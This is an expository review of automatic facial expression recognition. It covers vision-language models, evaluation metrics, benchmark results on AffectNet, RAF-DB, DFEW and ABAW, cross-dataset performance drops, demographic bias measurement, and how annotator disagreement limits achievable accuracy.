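A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text, so a user can give it the list of emotions in words. There are two main ways to do this.

CLIP, a widely used model of the first kind, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a sentence. Training brings the lists for matching images and sentences close together. To classify a face, the software writes a sentence for each emotion, such as "this is a face image of happiness", and measures how similar each sentence is to the image. These similarities replace the seven scores, and softmax converts them into probabilities.

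Without further training, CLIP scored only 20.07 percent on DFEW, where random guessing would score about 14. DFER-CLIP, a version trained on DFEW's own labels, scored 71.25 percent. Most of the improvement came from training on the labelled clips, and about one point came from replacing the emotion names with descriptions, written by a language model, of what the face does.

Models of the second kind generate text. They convert the image into a form that a large language model can process along with a written question, and the language model writes the answer. It can choose from a list, describe the face freely or explain its choice. An early example for emotion was Emotion-LLaMA, from 2024, which combined the language model LLaMA 2 with networks for images and sound. It scored 59.37 percent on DFEW without any training on that collection, about three times CLIP's result. This suggested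 that general knowledge could replace some of the labelled faces, but LLaMA 2 is now several generations old.

Scores for newer models depend heavily on how researchers prompt them. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which four experts had rated each face for 40 emotions. The benchmark's developers had concluded that vision-language models did no better than random guessing. But one of their prompts required the model to name exactly 25 emotions for every face. A model that detected three had to make up 22 more, and each of those counted as an error if the experts had rated it zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts no better than chance when given that prompt. The paper concluded that written answers understate what the models can do, and that better measurement moves their scores from below to above the level at which the experts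 agree with each other. That level is low for most of the 40 emotions, so exceeding it is a modest result.

### Chehre

Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Chehre*, tested several models on videos that had no single agreed label. They asked 203 students to act out 40 common face emojis on camera, which produced a much wider range of expressions than a list of emotions would, including sarcasm, dizziness and deep thought. To protect the students' privacy, they transferred the facial movements to 42 synthetic faces. Another 1,242 people then judged the resulting 2,111 videos, about 30 people per video.

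For each emoji, the researchers had collected up to six one-word labels from the performers' own descriptions of what it meant. The judges rated how well each label fitted the video, from 0 to 3, and picked the best two, or "None". They often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for the first choice was 0.305, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The models got the same labels and frames from the same videos. An answer counted as correct if it matched the label with the highest average human rating. In tests from July and August 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct on 43.5 percent of the videos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra on 42.7 percent. Four models with downloadable weights scored between 20.9 and 33.2 percent. Random guessing among the six labels and "None" would be correct about 14 percent of the time.

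These figures shouldn't be compared with scores on AffectNet or DFEW, because the labels change from video to video and many are not emotions. The figures also don't show the best that current models can do, because the researchers ran GPT-5.6-Terra with its reasoning switched off and Gemini 2.5 Flash was already an older model.

Some of the low score comes from videos that have no clear right answer. The researchers compared the 300 videos on which people disagreed most with the 300 on which they disagreed least. Gemini scored 27 percent on the first set and 60 percent on the second, and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 33 and 59 percent. Even on the clearer videos, both models missed the most popular human reading about four times in ten. The open models also often chose "None" when most people had seen an expression. One did this on 60 percent of the videos, compared with 3.4 percent for Gemini.

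Azari and colleagues also tested whether a model could reproduce the range of human opinions. They had five of the models rate each of the 600 videos 25 times, either with random variation in the output or with a different persona in each prompt, such as someone friendly and submissive. Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open model, best matched the spread of human ratings on the ambiguous videos when used with random variation. On the ordinary task, averaging the 25 answers helped with the ambiguous videos, where GPT-5.6-Terra's score rose from 33 to 44 percent with personas, but it brought no consistent gain on the clear ones.

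Both groups were students at a North American university with an average age of about 20, so disagreement in the wider population may well be larger. The judges also saw reconstructed faces, which may have lost some subtler movements.

### Why the output is still a word

A model that writes sentences can describe a face without a fixed list of labels, but the people testing it still need one to score its answers. Azari and colleagues gave the models candidate labels partly to avoid unrestricted text, which is hard to score. If a model answers "quietly pleased" and the reference label is "happy", somebody has to decide whether the answer is correct.

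The preference for labels is much older than these models. Campolo, in *Labels and Emotions*, traces it to the good fit between supervised machine learning and Ekman's forced-choice experiments. Supervised learning trains a program on inputs paired with known answers, or labels, and Ekman's experiments had the same form. Computer scientists could therefore adopt the psychologists' task almost unchanged, with the program in the participant's place.

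The alternative at the time, having experts code facial movement, was slow. Ekman and computer scientists met in 1992 to discuss how to automate the work. In a report on the meeting for the US National Science Foundation, Ekman estimated that an expert needed an hour to code one minute of video, after about 100 hours of training. Campolo calls this estimate optimistic. At that rate, ten hours of video would take one person 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. An annotator who only has to choose among seven familiar words needs very little training, and a web search for "angry face" supplies a rough label without an annotator.

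The labelled collections made it easier to keep working with the same labels. A new researcher can download the images, start from a pre-trained network, use a standard loss function and compare one percentage with those in earlier papers. Someone who wants to study blends or intensity has to find or create suitable annotations, choose a measure of success and explain why the result can't be compared with most of the literature.

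The number of studies on each task reflects this. Georgiou and colleagues reviewed 104 studies on named categories, compared with 22 on micro-expressions (which last less than half a second), 12 on states such as pain or depression, 10 on action units, 10 on valence and arousal, 5 on intensity and only 4 on compound expressions. The survey favoured influential papers and didn't count every study, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Newer methods have followed the same pattern. Of the ten studies that used vision-language models, nine worked on named categories and one on micro-expressions.

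Even the data for training language models on faces comes largely from the older collections. According to *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), FABA-Instruct consists of 19,877 AffectNet images with written explanations, UniFER draws on RAF-DB and AffectNet, and R1-Omni-RL uses 15,306 labelled clips from DFEW and MAFW for reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers. Software can easily check an answer against a single label. A model trained this way may write a fluent paragraph about a face, but much of what it has learned about expressions comes from one-word labels chosen by annotators.

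Incompatible annotations are another obstacle. To combine datasets annotated in different ways, researchers must either translate the labels, which loses information, or build a separate output for each type of annotation. Most large datasets include the basic emotion names, so these are the closest thing to a common format. This gives researchers a reason to use the seven-class protocol even when they would prefer richer labels.

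The labels also suit customers who want to know when to act, such as companies that monitor drivers or analyse calls. "If the driver looks angry, play a warning" is an easy rule to write and explain. A rule based on a valence of −0.4 and an arousal of 0.6 needs a threshold that someone has to justify.

### The case for keeping categories

Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, want the field to move from emotion categories to continuous scales, but they concede that categories have practical advantages. Annotators and users already share the vocabulary, and common benchmarks have let researchers build on each other's results. Categories can also work better than continuous scales when there is little training data or the emotion is weak, and they make it easier to combine facial expressions with voice and text. When one label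 isn't enough, annotators can add a secondary one.

Their evidence against categories is mixed. They analysed IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations in which each utterance has an emotion label and ratings of valence, arousal and dominance. Utterances labelled "happy" varied widely in arousal and dominance, so the label does omit differences that the annotators noticed.

Larsen and colleagues also ran three ready-made programs on the same utterances, one each for text, voice and face. All three gave the same label for only 4.18 percent of the utterances, and each gave a different label for 54 percent. The researchers see this as a sign that a single label doesn't fit, but poor programs would produce the same result. The three were trained on different data, and the voice program had no category for disgust. A fair test would need programs known to work well on this kind of material.

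In a third analysis, they followed the facial program's probabilities from frame to frame. Uncertainty was highest around the moments when the top label changed, which they attribute to the limits of categories. Some of this follows from the arithmetic of softmax. For the top label to change from happiness to surprise, the two probabilities have to become equal at some point, which makes uncertainty high even if the categories fit the face perfectly.

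The practical case for categories is therefore fairly strong when someone needs a quick, understandable answer and the expressions are clear. The case for storing only one label per image is weaker. Recording how many annotators chose each label preserves their disagreement, which a single label loses, and anyone who needs a single label can still use the most common one. This costs more because each image needs several annotators.

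## How accuracy is measured and what the scores show

The same program can score 68 percent on one test and 0.39 on another. The result depends on how researchers count mistakes, how often each emotion occurs among the test faces, and whether those faces resemble the ones in the training data.

### Four ways to count mistakes

**Accuracy** is the share of test faces for which the program's label matches the reference label. Every face counts equally, so the emotions that appear most often in the test set affect the score most.

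The other measures treat each emotion separately. *Recall* for fear is the share of the faces labelled fear that the program also calls fear. *Precision* for fear is the share of the faces the program calls fear that have that label. A program that calls every face fear has perfect recall for fear but very poor precision.

**Mean class accuracy** is the average of the recall values, with each emotion counting equally. Papers on video usually call it unweighted average recall, or UAR. **Weighted average recall** (WAR) multiplies each emotion's recall by that emotion's share of the test faces and adds the results, which gives the same number as accuracy. If n of the N test faces have a given emotion label and the program gets c of them right, that emotion contributes (n/N) × (c/n) = c/N, and the sum over all emotions is the share of correct answers.

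**Macro F1** uses both precision and recall. For each emotion,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for each class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all the classes. It runs from 0 to 1, though some papers multiply it by 100.

The choice of measure matters most when some emotions are rare. The Affective & Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild (ABAW) competitions have long used the Aff-Wild2 videos to compare programs frame by frame. Their expression test has eight classes, the usual seven plus "other" for anything else. Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues (2026) report in *From Affect to Complex Behavior* that 512,262 of the 1,504,436 frames in the 10th edition are labelled "other" and 468,069 are labelled neutral, but only 24,412 are labelled disgust and 19,830 fear.

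Suppose a program ignores the picture and always answers "other". It is right on 512,262 frames, an accuracy of 34 percent. Its recall is 1 for "other" and 0 for the remaining seven classes, so its mean class accuracy is 12.5 percent. Its precision for "other" is 0.34, which gives an F1 of 0.51 for that class. The remaining seven classes have an F1 of 0, so macro F1 is 0.51 divided by 8, or about 0.06.

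A program that guesses at random among the eight classes comes out differently:

| Rule | Accuracy (= WAR) | Mean class accuracy (UAR) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "other" | 34% | 12.5% | 0.06 |
| Guess at random | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.10 |

Neither program analyzes the face. The first scores far higher on accuracy, the second scores higher on macro F1, and they score the same on mean class accuracy.

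Macro F1 has a weakness too, because precision depends partly on how common an emotion is. A fairly good detector might find 80 percent of frightened faces and wrongly call 3 percent of all other faces frightened. On the ABAW frames, it would find 15,864 of those labelled fear but wrongly label about 44,500 others as fear, so its precision would be 0.26 and its F1 about 0.40. On a test with equal numbers of all eight classes, the same detector would get an F1 of 0.80. A macro F1 of 0.39 therefore doesn't mean that a program is wrong six times out of ten.

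Some papers report an accuracy for each emotion, which can be very misleading. *ExpressNet-MoE* (Banerjee, Gothwal and Biswas, 2025) reports 98.83 percent for disgust on FER-2013, although its program found only 36 percent of the disgusted faces. The higher figure includes every face that the program correctly did not call disgusted. Only 111 of the 7,178 test faces were labeled disgusted, so a program that never answered "disgust" would have scored 98.45 percent.

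### The current scores

The table gives the highest results under the standard set-up for each test in the survey by Georgiou and colleagues, together with the winning result at the 10th ABAW competition.

| Test | Material | Classes | Best score | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | web photographs | 7 | 68.37% accuracy | QWTR (2025) |
| AffectNet | web photographs | 8 | 68.50% accuracy | BReG-NeXt (2020) |
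| RAF-DB | web photographs | 7 | 92.57% accuracy | S2D (2024) and MHAN (2026) |
| FER-2013 | small grey web images | 7 | 74.09% accuracy | MLCNN (2019) |
| DFEW | film clips | 7 | 77.51% WAR | MMA-DFER (2024) |
| MAFW | film, TV and online clips | 11 | 58.45% WAR | MMA-DFER (2024) |
| FERV39k | video clips | 7 | 52.56% WAR | S2D (2024) |
| Aff-Wild2 (10th ABAW) | online video, frame by frame | 8 | 0.391 macro F1 | EagleonPamir1 (2026) |

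Some published scores are higher than any in the survey's table for the same tests. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, list a network called ResEmoteNet at 94.76 percent on RAF-DB and 72.93 percent on AffectNet.

The eight-class AffectNet record of 68.50 percent also looks odd. Adding contempt as the eighth class normally lowers a program's score by about two and a half to four and a half points. POSTER++ drops from 67.49 to 63.77 percent and MHAN from 67.74 to 65.08. Yet the record belongs to a 2020 network trained from scratch on images only 64 pixels square. The next best eight-class score in the survey, MHAN's 65.08, is probably a better guide to what current programs can do.

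### Why the scores do not form a ranking

Georgiou and colleagues warn against ranking even the programs within one column of the table, because the developers used different training data, image sizes and test procedures. For the same reason, the table can't reliably show which tests are harder, or whether programs recognize expressions better in RAF-DB's photographs than in FERV39k's videos.

The class lists differ in length, so random guessing gets about 14 percent with seven classes and 9 percent with MAFW's eleven. MMA-DFER's two scores also depend partly on the soundtrack. As the next section explains, the human labels are less reliable in some collections than in others, and unreliable labels limit how high a score can go.

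The mix of emotions in a test set also has a large effect on the scores. The official AffectNet validation set has 500 images of each emotion, so accuracy and mean class accuracy are the same there. RAF-DB's test set contains 1,185 happy faces and only 74 frightened ones. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) retrained POSTER++ on three collections and reported accuracy and macro F1 for each. Both were 0.67 on AffectNet. On RAF-DB they were 0.92 and 0.87, and on ExpW, a set of 91,793 web images in which happy and neutral faces predominate, they were 0.73 and 0.50. POSTER++ therefore had higher accuracy on ExpW than on AffectNet but a much lower macro F1.

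Test procedures vary too. RAF-DB has an official test set, but for DFEW and MAFW, researchers divide the clips into five parts, test on each part in turn and average the results. For AffectNet, they report results on the validation set, which developers can also use to decide when to stop training or which version to keep. This tends to inflate the score slightly, because the final version is chosen partly for what happened to work on those images. S2D's developers sampled two short clips from each test video and averaged the scores, while many others used one.

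Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. The five highest RAF-DB accuracies in the survey span 0.52 percentage points, or 16 of the 3,068 test images. If we treat the test images as a random sample, a score of 92.5 percent has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. For AffectNet's 3,500 seven-class images, the margin is about 1.5 points, and the top five scores span only about one point. Testing two programs on the same images can detect somewhat smaller differences than these margins suggest, but few papers report such a comparison.

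Studies divide the same data in different ways, which makes it hard to tell how much the field has improved. *Rethinking Affect Analysis* (2024) reran existing methods, dividing each collection the same way for all of them. The results challenged earlier claims of continuous progress, and the paper proposed its divisions as a standard.

### The ABAW expression competition

The ABAW competition avoids several of these problems. The organizers keep the labels of the test videos secret, each team may submit at most five sets of predictions, and no person appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Of the 548 videos in the 10th edition, 230 were for testing.

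The winning team, EagleonPamir1, reached a macro F1 of 0.391 by combining facial and audio features and smoothing the predictions over time. HSEmotion came second with 0.386, and the organizers' simple baseline got 0.225.

The runner-up's paper, *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (Savchenko and Tsypliakova, 2026), reports both accuracy and macro F1 for the same validation frames. The team's best model had an accuracy of 57.98 percent and a macro F1 of 0.474, so about ten points of the apparent difference between ABAW and other tests may come from the choice of measure.

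Their validation score of 0.474 was also well above the 0.386 they got on the secret test videos. One likely reason is that, after training, they searched for the correction to each emotion's score that gave the highest F1 on the validation frames. This is a reasonable way to handle rare emotions, but it inflates the validation score. The test videos also show different people, who may be harder to read.

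Much of the team's improvement came from averaging predictions over neighbouring frames rather than from recognizing single faces better. With the same facial features and corrections, averaging raised macro F1 from 0.414 to 0.449, because expressions rarely change from one frame to the next. A version that used only the soundtrack, with the same kind of smoothing, came fairly close at 0.388.

The 0.391 has no direct successor because ABAW (2026) dropped the separate expression ranking for the 11th edition, which accompanied a conference in September 2026. Programs had to predict expressions, action units, and valence and arousal for about 221,000 still frames from the Aff-Wild2 videos. Because the official score adds up one figure for each of these three tasks, a team can do well overall with mediocre expression recognition. A perfect program would score 3, and the baseline scored 0.45.

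Two entrants published their expression results on the validation frames. Bakin and Savchenko (2026), in *HSEmotion Team at the 11th ABAW Challenge*, report a macro F1 of 0.46. Their two networks scored only 0.33 and 0.34 before smoothing and other corrections, and they chose the settings for those corrections on the same validation frames. Sun and Gao (2026), in *Task-Specific Feature Fusion Method for Multi-Task Affective Behavior Analysis*, report 0.42.

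Sun and Gao also divided the videos into five groups and tested their method on each group after training it on the other four. Macro F1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.51, with an average of 0.42. The 15-point difference came entirely from which videos were in the test, so a half-point gap between first and second place in a competition is weak evidence that the winning method is better.

### Reports of more than 70 percent on AffectNet

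Two recent papers seem to contradict the claim that the best scores on AffectNet are below 70 percent. Banerjee and colleagues report that their network, ExpressNet-MoE, scores 74.77 percent with seven classes and 72.55 percent with eight. Nasiri, Alavi and Rashti report 79.50 percent with seven classes in *Enhancing Facial Emotion Recognition Using YOLO11 Classification on the AffectNet Dataset*.

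ExpressNet-MoE combines three image networks with a "mixture of experts", a set of small networks. For each face, the program picks the two small networks that seem most useful. Citing limits on computing power, its developers used 28,175 AffectNet images, 22,540 for training and 5,635 for testing. For the seven-class version, they removed contempt, which left 4,987 test images.

The new test portion had between 572 and 923 images per emotion, so it was not the official validation set, which has 500 for each. Surprise was the largest class in the subset and neutral the smallest, whereas happy and neutral faces far outnumber all others in the full AffectNet collection, so the subset was not a random sample either. The selected images may have been clearer or better labeled than average.

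The best evidence that the images explain the high score is the network's performance in the same paper on RAF-DB and FER-2013, where the test sets were the standard size. It scored 84.29 percent on RAF-DB and 64.66 percent on FER-2013, about eight and nine points below the best programs in the survey. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance in RAF-DB and to small, grey, badly labelled images in FER-2013. But a network that is eight or nine points behind on two standard tests is unlikely to be six points ahead on a third unless that test is easier than usual.

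Nasiri and colleagues trained a general-purpose image classifier, YOLO11X-CLS, on AffectNet without first aligning the faces. They wanted to know whether a large enough network could do without the special components that other developers add. They too made their own split of the images, with 70 percent for training, 20 for validation and 10 for testing, so their accuracy of 79.50 percent wasn't measured on the official set.

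Dividing the data differently for testing can raise accuracy a good deal without any improvement in the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program recognizes 90 percent of happy faces and 63 percent of faces in each of the other six classes. On a test with equal numbers of each class, its accuracy is 67 percent. If half the test faces are happy, which can easily happen with web photographs, its accuracy rises to 76.5 percent. Nasiri and colleagues write that they reorganized the data to ensure a balanced evaluation, but they don't give the number of images per class.

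Random division can also put very similar pictures in both the training and test sets. A web collection may contain several photographs of the same celebrity at the same event, and a program trained on one has an advantage when tested on another. The ABAW organizers prevent this by keeping each person in a single set.

The size of the claimed improvement is also doubtful. Nasiri and colleagues say their classifier beat the previous best by 10.81 points, which implies an earlier record of 68.69 percent. Banerjee and colleagues list exactly that figure for a method called Norface, but as an eight-class result. One of the two papers has probably put the figure in the wrong category.

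The reported percentages may be accurate for the images the researchers tested, but they can't be compared with the 68.37 percent from the official validation set, so they aren't evidence that anyone has passed 70 percent on the usual test. Researchers could check by running the programs on the 3,500 official images, after making sure that none of those were in the training data. Banerjee and colleagues have published their code, which should make this fairly easy.

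The same problem occurs with other collections. The survey includes an 80.72 percent result on FER-2013, but Georgiou and colleagues did not count it as the highest score because it comes from a tenfold division of the images, not from the official test set.

### Unfamiliar faces

All of the scores so far come from within-dataset tests, in which the training and test images belong to the same collection. So do 184 of the 185 results in the survey's main tables. Someone who buys an expression recognition program will use it on faces from outside the collection it was trained on.

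Cross-dataset tests imitate this situation. S2D's developers trained one version of their program on AffectNet and another on RAF-DB, then tested both versions on each dataset. On RAF-DB, the version trained on RAF-DB scored 92.21 percent and the version trained on AffectNet scored 76.16 percent. On AffectNet, the version trained on AffectNet scored 66.42 percent and the version trained on RAF-DB scored 47.57 percent. The version trained on the other dataset scored 16 to 19 points lower in each test, although both datasets consist of web photographs with the same seven labels.

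Jamróz and colleagues found much the same with POSTER++. The table shows accuracy, with macro F1 in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 0.67 (0.67) | 0.75 (0.63) | 0.54 (0.39) |
| RAF-DB | 0.49 (0.47) | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.52 (0.39) |
| ExpW | 0.42 (0.36) | 0.77 (0.59) | 0.73 (0.50) |

The accuracy losses between AffectNet and RAF-DB are almost identical to S2D's, which is reassuring because a different team measured them with a different program. DAN and DMUE, the other two programs that Jamróz and colleagues retrained, also scored highest on each collection when they had trained on it. After training on RAF-DB, DAN was 76 percent accurate on RAF-DB and 37 percent accurate on ExpW.

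The scores within a column of the table show how much accuracy a model loses on unfamiliar faces, because they come from the same test set. On RAF-DB, POSTER++ gets 0.92 when trained on RAF-DB and 0.75 when trained on AffectNet, a loss of 17 points. Comparing scores within a row hides this loss because RAF-DB is an easier test than AffectNet, where the AffectNet-trained version gets only 0.67.

Accuracy also hides part of the drop in performance when a model moves to a different dataset. When POSTER++ moved from ExpW to RAF-DB, its accuracy was 0.77 but its macro F1 was only 0.59, because it still recognized the many happy faces and did much worse on some of the rarer classes.

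The collections differ in their labels as well as their faces, because different annotators labelled each one, following different instructions. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that the average face with a given label varies from one collection to another. A program trained on one group's labels can therefore be marked wrong because another group labelled the test faces differently. When they tested POSTER++ on AffectNet, the version trained on RAF-DB mostly confused surprise with fear, and sadness with neutral and disgust. The version trained on ExpW labelled too many faces neutral, probably because ExpW has so many neutral faces. Some of the 16 to 19 points may reflect disagreement between annotators and not a failure to detect what the face is doing, but cross-dataset tests alone can't separate the two.

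Older and simpler networks show a similar pattern. A ResNet-50 trained on RAF-DB averaged 58.79 percent on five other datasets. It scored 71.32 percent on posed expressions from the laboratory dataset CK+, but about 50 percent on JAFFE, a small set of posed photographs of Japanese women, and 54.49 percent on FER-2013.

Developers can recover some of the loss through *domain adaptation*, in which the program also trains on unlabelled images from the new collection. One such method, AGRA, raised the average over the same five collections from 58.79 to 66.13 percent. Most of the gain came from the two laboratory collections, and the gain on ExpW was only about one point. The method requires images from the place where the program will run, which a buyer may not have or may not be allowed to collect.

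The evidence covers only a few programs and collections, so the drop won't always be exactly 16 or 19 points. But nearly every result shows a drop, so buyers have good reason to treat a within-dataset score as an optimistic estimate.

### Commercial programs and human observers

Most commercial developers don't disclose their training data, so tests by outside researchers are usually closer to cross-dataset tests. In the best-known one, by Dupré and colleagues (2020), people averaged 72 percent and the best of the eight programs averaged 62 percent. The two best programs came close to the human observers on posed expressions, but the programs did consistently worse on spontaneous ones, while still beating chance.

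Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers (2021), in *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, found a similar divide with photographs when they compared human raters with Microsoft's Azure Face API, Megvii's Face++ and Noldus's FaceReader. On posed pictures from standard collections, the programs mostly matched the raters. All three did much worse on stills of actors in film scenes, although Azure was about as good as the raters. Both the programs and the raters often called the film faces neutral, which suggests that many of those faces showed little emotion.

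These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the programs are older than most of the networks in the table of scores, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion recognition from its face service. But the results fit those of the cross-dataset tests, in which programs do best on clear expressions similar to those in their training data.

Newer comparisons usually test general vision-language models and don't measure quite the same thing. In the emoji test by Azari and colleagues, for example, people supplied the correct answers, so there is no separate human score to compare with a model's. Comparing Gemini's 43.5 percent on that test with the 72 percent in Dupré's study therefore can't show whether people are still ahead, or by how much.

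### Differences between groups of people

A program can also work better for some groups than for others, which an average score doesn't show. Researchers usually test for this by calculating mean class accuracy separately for, say, men and women, and subtracting one from the other. The difference is hard to interpret because the photographs of the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to gender.

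In *Deconfounding demographic bias estimation in FER*, a poster for the 2026 ABAW workshop, Ferre, Valle and colleagues measured how much head pose and lighting affect the result. In one example, their program's average recall on frontal faces was 76.60 percent for men and 69.01 for women, a gap of 7.59 points. On faces turned to the side, it was 68.51 percent for men and 68.72 for women, so there was practically no gap.

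The overall gap therefore depends on what share of each group's pictures are frontal, even when the program and its treatment of any particular photograph stay the same. Suppose half of the women's pictures are frontal, so women average about 68.9 percent. If 90 percent of the men's pictures are frontal, men average 75.8 percent and the gap is almost 7 points. If only 10 percent are, men average 69.3 percent and the gap is less than half a point.

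To remove this effect, Ferre and colleagues sort the faces into bins by head pose or brightness, calculate the average recall for men and for women in each bin, and average the bins with equal weight. They first checked the method on Multi-PIE, a collection of images taken in a laboratory with controlled camera angles and lighting. When poses were similar for both groups, the gap in favour of men was 4.51 points. When they chose test images so that pose differed between men and women, the gap rose to 6.39. The correction reduced it to 4.29, close to the original value.

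On everyday images, the correction worked in both directions:

| Collection | Men's recall minus women's | After correcting for pose | After correcting for lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aff-Wild2 | 4.23 | 6.25 | 3.71 |
| AffectNet+ | 2.82 | 3.10 | 2.46 |
| RAF-DB | −0.82 | −1.74 | −0.09 |

On Aff-Wild2, correcting for pose widened the gap between men and women by about two points. On RAF-DB, where the program did slightly better for women, correcting for pose doubled the gap and correcting for lighting nearly removed it. A gap of several points remained on Aff-Wild2 after either correction, so bad photographs don't fully explain bias in expression recognition.

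The study used only one fairly simple network, trained from scratch on images 100 pixels square. It divided pose and lighting into just two bins each and compared only men and women. The groups may also have differed in age, in how strongly they expressed emotion or in whether they wore glasses, and the correction doesn't account for any of these differences.

Similar studies of ethnicity or age face a more basic obstacle, because most image collections don't record these characteristics. Some researchers have used software to guess them. Lian and Celiktutan (2025), in *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models*, warn that such guesses may distort the results. If the software makes more mistakes with one group, or is influenced by the expression itself, the measured gap combines its errors with those of the expression recognition model. *Rethinking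 Affect Analysis* takes the slower approach of supplying race, gender and age annotations for existing collections.

Even with reliable group labels, equal scores don't guarantee fair treatment. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), a study of bias in four widely used collections, lists cultural and personal differences between annotators among the sources of bias. If annotators tend to see anger in the neutral faces of one group, a program that learns to do the same will get a high score for that group. Recall measures agreement with the annotators, so it can't reveal a bias that the program shares with them. Artificial faces don't necessarily solve this. The study cites earlier research in which synthetic collections reproduced the biases of the real photographs they were based on.

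## How disagreement among human labellers limits accuracy

If one person sees fear in a photograph and another sees surprise, only one of those answers can become the reference label, and a program that gives the other is marked wrong. The AffectNet dataset is useful for studying the size of this effect because its developers measured how often their annotators disagreed.

### How AffectNet got its labels

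Mollahosseini and colleagues hired 12 annotators at the University of Denver instead of using anonymous online workers, whose labels vary a lot in quality. The annotators had a tutorial and three training sessions in which they labelled images and reviewed the results. For each photograph, an annotator chose one of eleven answers: the eight expression classes; "none", for an expression missing from the list, such as boredom or shame; "uncertain"; or "non-face", for drawings, watermarked faces and failed detections.

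The budget allowed for only one annotator per image, but to check consistency, a second annotator labelled 36,000 of the images without knowing the first annotator's answer or the search term used to find the image. The two annotators agreed on 60.7 percent of these images.

The table shows how often the second annotator agreed when the first had chosen a given answer, and which different answer was most common.

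| One annotator's answer | Other annotator agreed | Most common different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 79.6% | neutral (6.3%) |
| Sad | 69.7% | neutral (11.8%) |
| Disgust | 67.6% | anger (13.1%) |
| Contempt | 66.9% | neutral (10.2%) |
| Surprise | 66.5% | fear (14.0%) |
| Anger | 62.3% | neutral (8.1%) |
| Fear | 61.1% | surprise (15.3%) |
| Neutral | 50.8% | none (11.1%) |
| Non-face | 83.9% | happy (3.8%) |
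| Uncertain | 20.6% | neutral (13.5%) |
| None | 9.6% | neutral (22.6%) |

Neutral has the lowest agreement of the eight classes, which suggests that people often disagree about whether a face shows any expression. Annotators confuse fear and surprise in both directions, as people did in Ekman's early studies. Agreement on "none" is low because when one annotator thought no listed emotion fitted a face, the other usually thought one did.

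Mollahosseini and colleagues set these 36,000 images aside as a test set, so they had to settle the disagreements. If one of the two labels matched the search term, they used it, which resolved 29.5 percent of the disagreements. For the rest they picked one of the two at random, so about 28 percent of the test images have a randomly chosen label. Most published scores come from the separate validation set, where the rate of disagreement is unknown because no second person labelled the images.

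### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose 70 percent of annotators would call a certain face happy and 30 percent would call it neutral. Two annotators picked at random would agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The best a program can do is answer "happy", which would match a random annotator 70 percent of the time, more often than two annotators match each other.

The same reasoning gives a range for a whole collection. For each image, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of annotators who would choose each label. Then

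A = the average over all images of (p₁² + p₂² + …)

C = the average over all images of the largest p

where A is the expected agreement between two annotators and C is the highest accuracy that any program can reach against one annotator's label.

C can't be lower than A. Each p² is at most p times the largest p, and the shares add up to 1, so the sum of the squares is at most the largest p. C also can't be higher than the square root of A. The square of the largest p is one of the terms in the sum, so the largest p is at most the square root of the sum, and an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. This gives

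A ≤ C ≤ √A

With A at 0.607, the ceiling lies between 60.7 and 77.9 percent.

Where the ceiling falls in that range depends on how the disagreement is spread over the images. If annotators are unanimous about 21 percent of the images and split evenly between two labels on all the others, agreement and the ceiling are both 60.7 percent. If every image splits 73 to 27 between two labels, agreement is still 60.7 percent, but the ceiling is 73 percent. A ceiling close to 77.9 percent would require one label to get most of the votes on every image, with the remaining votes spread over many labels.

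### Does the range apply to the benchmark?

The derivation assumes that the annotators answer independently, which the blind procedure makes reasonable. It also assumes that they are interchangeable. If one annotator uses "contempt" more freely than the others, a program that could identify who labelled each image could beat the ceiling.

The 60.7 percent agreement is less comparable with scores on the official benchmark. It covers eleven possible answers on a random sample of images, while researchers test programs on seven or eight classes with 500 validation images each. Happy faces, on which people agree most, make up a much smaller share of the validation set than of the random sample.

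In the table of agreement, the average across the eight expression classes, weighted equally, is 66 percent. A second annotator would score about this on the eight-class validation set if "none", "uncertain" and "non-face" counted as wrong. Leaving out the cases where the second annotator gave one of those three answers raises the average to 72 percent. Without contempt, the seven-class figures are 65 and 73 percent. A person who had to choose an emotion every time would probably score between the lower and higher figures.

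The upper limit of 77.9 percent does not apply to AffectNet's validation set, because a program can take advantage of the equal class sizes. Contempt is so rare in AffectNet that an image with that label was at least 25 times as likely to enter the validation set as one labelled happy. If 80 percent of annotators would call a certain kind of smirk happy and 20 percent would call it contemptuous, about 86 percent of the validation images of such smirks would therefore be labelled "contempt". A program that always answered "contempt" for these faces would be right that often, which is more than the 82 percent given by the square root of the annotators' agreement on them.

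The best established seven-class score, a little over 68 percent, lies between the two estimates for a second annotator. Current programs seem to match AffectNet's labels about as often as another trained person would. People would dispute many of those labels, so it is misleading to say that the programs fail to recognise a third of all expressions. But 68 percent isn't necessarily the limit. A program that always found the most common reading of a face should do better than one annotator, though we can't work out how much better from the agreement figures.

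### Labels that few people would choose

Some disagreement comes from labels that hardly anyone else would have chosen. Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, asked 13 people to relabel 800 AffectNet images, 100 from each of the eight classes. Of the 10,400 new answers, 83 percent differed from the original label. Random choice among eight labels would differ 87.5 percent of the time, so the new answers matched the original labels only slightly more often than chance. The participants relabelled many of the faces as neutral or happy, including a large number originally labelled contempt.

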